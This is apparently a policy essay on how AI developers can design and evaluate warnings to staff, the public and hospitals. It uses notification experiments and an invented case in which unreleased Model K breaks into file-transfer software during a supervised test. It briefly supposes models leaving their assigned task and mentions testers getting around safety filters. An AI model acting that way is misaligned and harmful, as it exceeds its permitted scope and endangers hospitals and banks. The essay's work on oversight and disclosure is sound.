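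Users are likely to use information if it helps them get something they want, they can understand it, and it reaches them in the right format when and where they make the decision. Similarly, companies respond to users' reactions only if those reactions affect something managers care about and reach managers in a form they can interpret.

Even a clear notice can fail. A 1988 American law requires large employers to give workers 60 days' warning of a plant closure. Fung and colleagues rate the law ineffective because the warning often comes too late for a union or town to change the decision, and it gives workers no help in finding another job.

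A hospital's IT staff usually work from a list of pending updates, so a warning about a software flaw should appear on that list. An engineer should see a warning about a model on the screen where she starts a job with it. A developer's staff reports should go to the meeting that decides whether to release the model, because otherwise they can pile up without affecting any decision.

Embedding makes people more likely to act, but it doesn't ensure that the action reduces harm. Fung and colleagues rated restaurant grades as highly effective because of a fall in food poisoning that later researchers could not confirm. A developer therefore needs to choose an action that reduces harm, as well as persuade people to take it.

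### Experiments with security notices

The experiments closest to an AI developer's warning are those in which researchers told website owners about faults in their sites. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) studied 4,594 owners of German sites that used Google's visitor-tracking tool without a legally required privacy setting. After two months and one reminder, 56.6 per cent of notified owners had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2 per cent of a control group.

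The researchers also varied the notice at random. The table shows the share of owners who had fixed the fault after about a month, before any reminder.

| What varied | Version | Share who fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Email | 34% |
| Medium | Letter | 44% |
| Sender | Computer science researchers | 39% |
| Sender | Private citizen | 40% |
| Sender | Legal researchers | 45% |
| Message | Harm to visitors' privacy | 30% |
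| Message | Breach of the law | 43% |
| Message | Breach of the law, with possible fines | 50% |
| No notice | | 7% |

The message mattered most, and among senders only the difference between the two research groups was statistically reliable. Nearly half of the notified owners used an online checker to test their site for the fault. Such help was needed because about a fifth of those who answered a later survey had not known their site used the tracking tool.

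Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, tested notices about security faults, such as exposed databases, on 1,359 operators of German websites. Letters raised the share who fixed the fault by up to 25 percentage points compared with emails. Describing how an attacker could use the fault could lower that share. AI developers already have good reason to leave such descriptions out, and this result suggests that doing so need not make a disclosure less effective.

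Both experiments used faults that were easy to fix. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it, so hospitals might respond more slowly. Post is too slow for an urgent warning, but a developer could send it through an organisation the recipient already trusts, such as a national cybersecurity agency.

### Three notices about one discovery

The following example is invented. On a Monday, a developer finds that its unreleased Model K can carry out serious cyberattacks. In a supervised test, the model broke into Program X, which hospitals and banks use to transfer files. That evening the developer restricts access to the model and reports the flaw to the maintainers of Program X and to the regulator. On Tuesday it sends this notice to all staff.

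> Model K can break into well-protected computer systems. If you run it, stop every job by 5 p.m. today unless the safety desk has approved it. If you do not work with our models, you have nothing to do today. In a supervised test on Monday, Model K broke into widely used software without human help. We do not know whether it would try this outside a test. We have limited access to 40 people and blocked its internet connection. If you see any model try to enter a system outside its task, stop the job, keep the log and ring the safety desk. You do not need proof or your manager's permission. You can also report through the anonymous form or to your staff representative, our outside evaluator or the regulator. You may show test results and logs to the evaluator and the regulator, but to no one else outside the company. We will not dismiss anyone, or cut their pay, shares or access to models,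 for an honest report, even a mistaken one. The board has added this promise to your contract. The safety desk will answer every question by Friday, and we will not release Model K while a serious report remains unresolved.

The notice covers reports made without proof because employees often wait for solid data before they raise a concern. The promise covers shares because many AI employees have more to lose in shares than in salary. The promise belongs in the contract because one made by email may be hard to enforce.

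The developer publishes a notice to the public the same afternoon, so nobody has to leak the news to get it out.

> We have an unreleased AI model that can break into some well-protected computer systems. Only 40 of our staff can use it, and we have blocked its connection to the internet. We recommend turning on automatic updates on your phone and computer, which protects them from many attacks, whoever carries them out. This does not protect your bank or hospital, and we are helping the makers of their software to repair it. An outside evaluator is checking our tests and safeguards. We will publish a summary of its findings, including any disagreement with us, by the 30th.

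The developer can't usefully tell hospitals about the flaw until the hospitals can fix it. A few days before the repair is ready, the national cybersecurity agency asks hospitals to have staff available for an urgent update, without naming the program. Attackers can study a repair to work out what it fixes, so the next notice goes out as soon as the maintainers release the repair.

> Install version 9 of Program X by Friday. Earlier versions have a serious flaw, which an AI model found in our laboratory. We know of no attack that uses it, but other people or models may find it soon. Use the maintainers' checking tool to find out whether you have Program X, because a supplier may have installed it for you. If you cannot install version 9 by Friday, ring the helpline, which is open all night. Do not switch off anything patients depend on without speaking to the clinical staff who use it. If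 you find any of the warning signs on the national cybersecurity agency's website, tell the agency. To check that this notice is genuine, ring the agency on a number you already have. If the law requires you to keep patient or customer data secure, having an earlier version of Program X may put you in breach.

The table shows what the developer leaves out of each notice for security, and the main action it requests.

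| Notice | Left out | Action requested |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | The program's name, the flaw and the model's methods | Stop unapproved jobs and report odd behaviour |
| Public | The program's name, the flaw, the model's methods and details of internal safeguards | Turn on automatic updates |
| Organisations | How the flaw works and how the model found it | Check for the program and install the repair |

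The notices are short and use ordinary words. Fagotto and Fung recommend that chemical warnings say "tears" instead of "lacrimation". Guidelines for warnings often call for a signal word such as "danger", the hazard, its consequences and how to avoid it. But Sattler and colleagues found that this advice is based mainly on which warnings people said they preferred, and that a warning may not need every element. The instruction on how to avoid the hazard is the part to keep. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* (2014) reviewed 16 experiments, which had mixed results, and Harvard's Ash Center reports that projects were more likely to succeed when they recommended "a clear course of action".

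### When someone else should get the details

A developer should give the details to an intermediary when individuals can't interpret them, keep them secure or act on them alone. For example, American banks have had to publish figures on their mortgage lending since 1975, and these now include borrowers' race, income and neighbourhood. One rejected applicant would struggle to prove discrimination from her own case, but advocacy groups used the figures to negotiate with banks. Regulators also consider a bank's lending record when it wants to merge. Fung and colleagues rate this system as highly effective.

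A regulator is the right recipient when the response requires legal power or has to cover a whole industry. In the example, the regulator could order the developer to keep Model K offline, or ask rival developers to test their own models for the same ability.

An outside evaluator is more useful when people need to know whether the developer's claims are true. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

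Staff who share a worry but fear being the first to raise it need a union or an elected representative. A representative can ask managers why they approved a test while keeping the name of the engineer who objected private. Fagotto and Fung wrote in 2003 that unions in the steel, petrochemical and car industries had pressed employers to replace dangerous chemicals, but only 13 per cent of American workers belonged to a union at the time. A developer without a union could let staff elect a representative and give that person protected time and access to test results.

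Intermediaries also have their own interests. An advocacy group may exaggerate a danger to attract members, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access may soften its criticism. The staff notice therefore lists several contacts, so one unresponsive recipient can't stop a warning.

### Cost, leaks and alarm

The staff time spent on a notice costs little compared with a serious attack, though developers may object that notices cost too much. If 5,000 employees each spend five minutes on a notice, it takes about 417 hours of work. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come from setting up the process, but they did not estimate that cost.

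The larger problem may be that repeated notices lose people's attention. By the end of the German experiment on privacy settings, some owners recognised the researchers' messages and no longer read them properly. The same could happen to a developer that sends an all-staff notice about every minor finding. It should save these notices for findings that require people to do something, and put the rest where interested staff can look them up.

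The objection about leaks is stronger. A notice to thousands of employees will probably reach a journalist or a rival, so the developer should write it assuming it will leak. The staff notice contains nothing that would help someone attack Program X. But rivals could learn from it that Model K is very capable, and might speed up their own work. The developer can't avoid that entirely if it wants its staff to take precautions.

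A notice may cause less panic than some managers fear. Of the 764 website owners who contacted the researchers in the privacy experiment, 260 thanked them and 19 complained. The chemical workers described earlier also coped fairly well with much worse news. But a missing privacy setting is not very frightening, and Sattler and colleagues report that people under greater stress comply less with warnings.

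People may also respond to a disclosure in the wrong way. Among the owners who fixed the privacy fault, 36 per cent removed the tracking tool, although changing one setting would have been enough. That did little harm, but a hospital that responded to a cyber warning by switching off its patient records could hurt people. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) gives a worse example: some people used public registers of sex offenders' addresses to attack the offenders. A notice should therefore warn against any harmful response that readers might think sensible, as the notice to hospitals does.

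### Deciding what to measure

A developer should decide what would count as success before it sends a notice. Otherwise it can pick whichever figure happens to improve. With five independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to improve when the notice has no effect is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

It should therefore name one main outcome and treat the others as supporting evidence. For Model K, these could be the outcomes:

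| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Share of a random sample of staff who can say what to do if a model leaves its task |
| Questions asked | Share of staff who ask the safety desk a question within a week |
| Reports filed (main outcome) | Share of staff who report a concern within four weeks |
| Precautions taken | Share of unapproved jobs that staff stop by the deadline |
| Time to correction | Days until the company resolves a report or a hospital installs the repair |

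The developer should measure whether staff understand the notice separately from whether they act on it, because the remedy depends on which is failing. If staff can't say what to do, the developer should rewrite the notice. If they can say but don't do it, clearer wording won't help much, and the developer should check whether they have time to act and trust the promise of protection. Only a sample of staff should take the quiz, since the questions could remind people to act.

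### Sending it to some teams first

To find out whether a notice changes behaviour, the developer can send it to randomly chosen teams first and compare them with teams that get it four weeks later. It shouldn't do this with the real warning about Model K, because the later teams could cause an accident while they waited, but it can run the trial beforehand with a less urgent finding. It can also send some hospitals a notice with the paragraph about legal duties, send others the same notice without it at the same time, and see which group makes repairs faster.

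Teams talk to each other, so some people in the group notified later will hear about the finding early, which will make the notice look less effective than it is. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues on the Internet* (2021) warns that people may also change their behaviour if they discover the experiment. Researchers sometimes hide a study for that reason, but an employer that deceived its staff about safety would damage the trust that reporting depends on. The employer could instead tell staff that it regularly tests its notices, without saying which ones.

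The trial also needs enough people. Suppose that 5 per cent of staff normally report a concern within four weeks, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 10 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect that isn't there, which gives the figure 1.96 in the formula, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which gives 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is

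(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

This formula treats each person as independent, but members of a team share a manager and influence one another. If the developer assigns whole teams, it has to multiply the result by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the size of a team and r measures how alike its members are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With teams of 20 and an assumed r of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 840 people, or 42 teams.

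OpenAI or Anthropic could manage a trial of 1,680 people, but a company with only 200 people working on the model would have just 100 in each group. Even if those people acted independently, the smallest rise the trial could reliably detect would be from 5 to about 17 per cent. Such a company would do better to interview staff, or to combine its results with those of other developers that used the same notice.

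### Measuring how long a repair takes

Some hospitals will not have installed the repair when the trial ends, and others will stop answering. Maass and colleagues dealt with unfinished repairs by using survival analysis, a method from medical research that tracks the share of cases still unresolved as time passes. Suppose that a developer warns 100 hospitals and 20 install the repair on day 3. Ten then stop answering. Of the 70 left, 35 install it on day 10. The estimated share still exposed is

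(1 − 20/100) × (1 − 35/70) = 40%

so 60 per cent have made the repair. Dividing the 55 known repairs by 100 would have treated all ten silent hospitals as failures. The method assumes instead that they behaved like the rest, which may be too generous.

The developer should publish the share still exposed after a day, a week and a month, because an average can hide slow cases. In the privacy experiment, half of the sites that made the repair did so within about two hours of the first check, but some took so much longer that the mean was five days. The developer should also count a chain of 50 hospitals with one computer department as a single case, much as Maass and colleagues gave each owner equal weight, however many sites that owner ran.

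### Why the number of reports can mislead

The total number of reports is the easiest figure to collect, but it depends on how often something goes wrong as well as on how willing people are to report it. Suppose a company had 40 worrying incidents in the month before a notice, and staff reported four of them, or 10 per cent. The table shows three possible outcomes for the month after the notice.

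| After the notice | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff speak up more | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| The models behave worse | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| Staff prevent incidents and speak up more | 20 | 20% | 4 |

The total triples in both of the first two cases, although the company has become more open in one and more dangerous in the other. In the third, the notice has halved the number of incidents and doubled the share that staff report, so the total hasn't changed. A manager who looked only at the total would conclude that the notice had failed.

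Comparing randomly chosen teams over the same month removes some of this confusion, because a change in the models should affect both groups. It doesn't solve the third case, since the notice may prevent incidents only in the teams that got it. The safety desk can get a clearer answer by planting harmless imitations of a warning sign, such as a log entry that appears to show a model leaving its task. If it plants 50 in each group and staff report 10 in one and 20 in the other, it knows the second group reported twice the share.

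Reports also differ in value. Eight people may report the same incident, or a nervous team may report dozens of harmless errors. The developer should count separate incidents, record how many turned out to be serious, and check what was done about them, because a few reports that lead to repairs protect people more than a larger number that nobody investigates.
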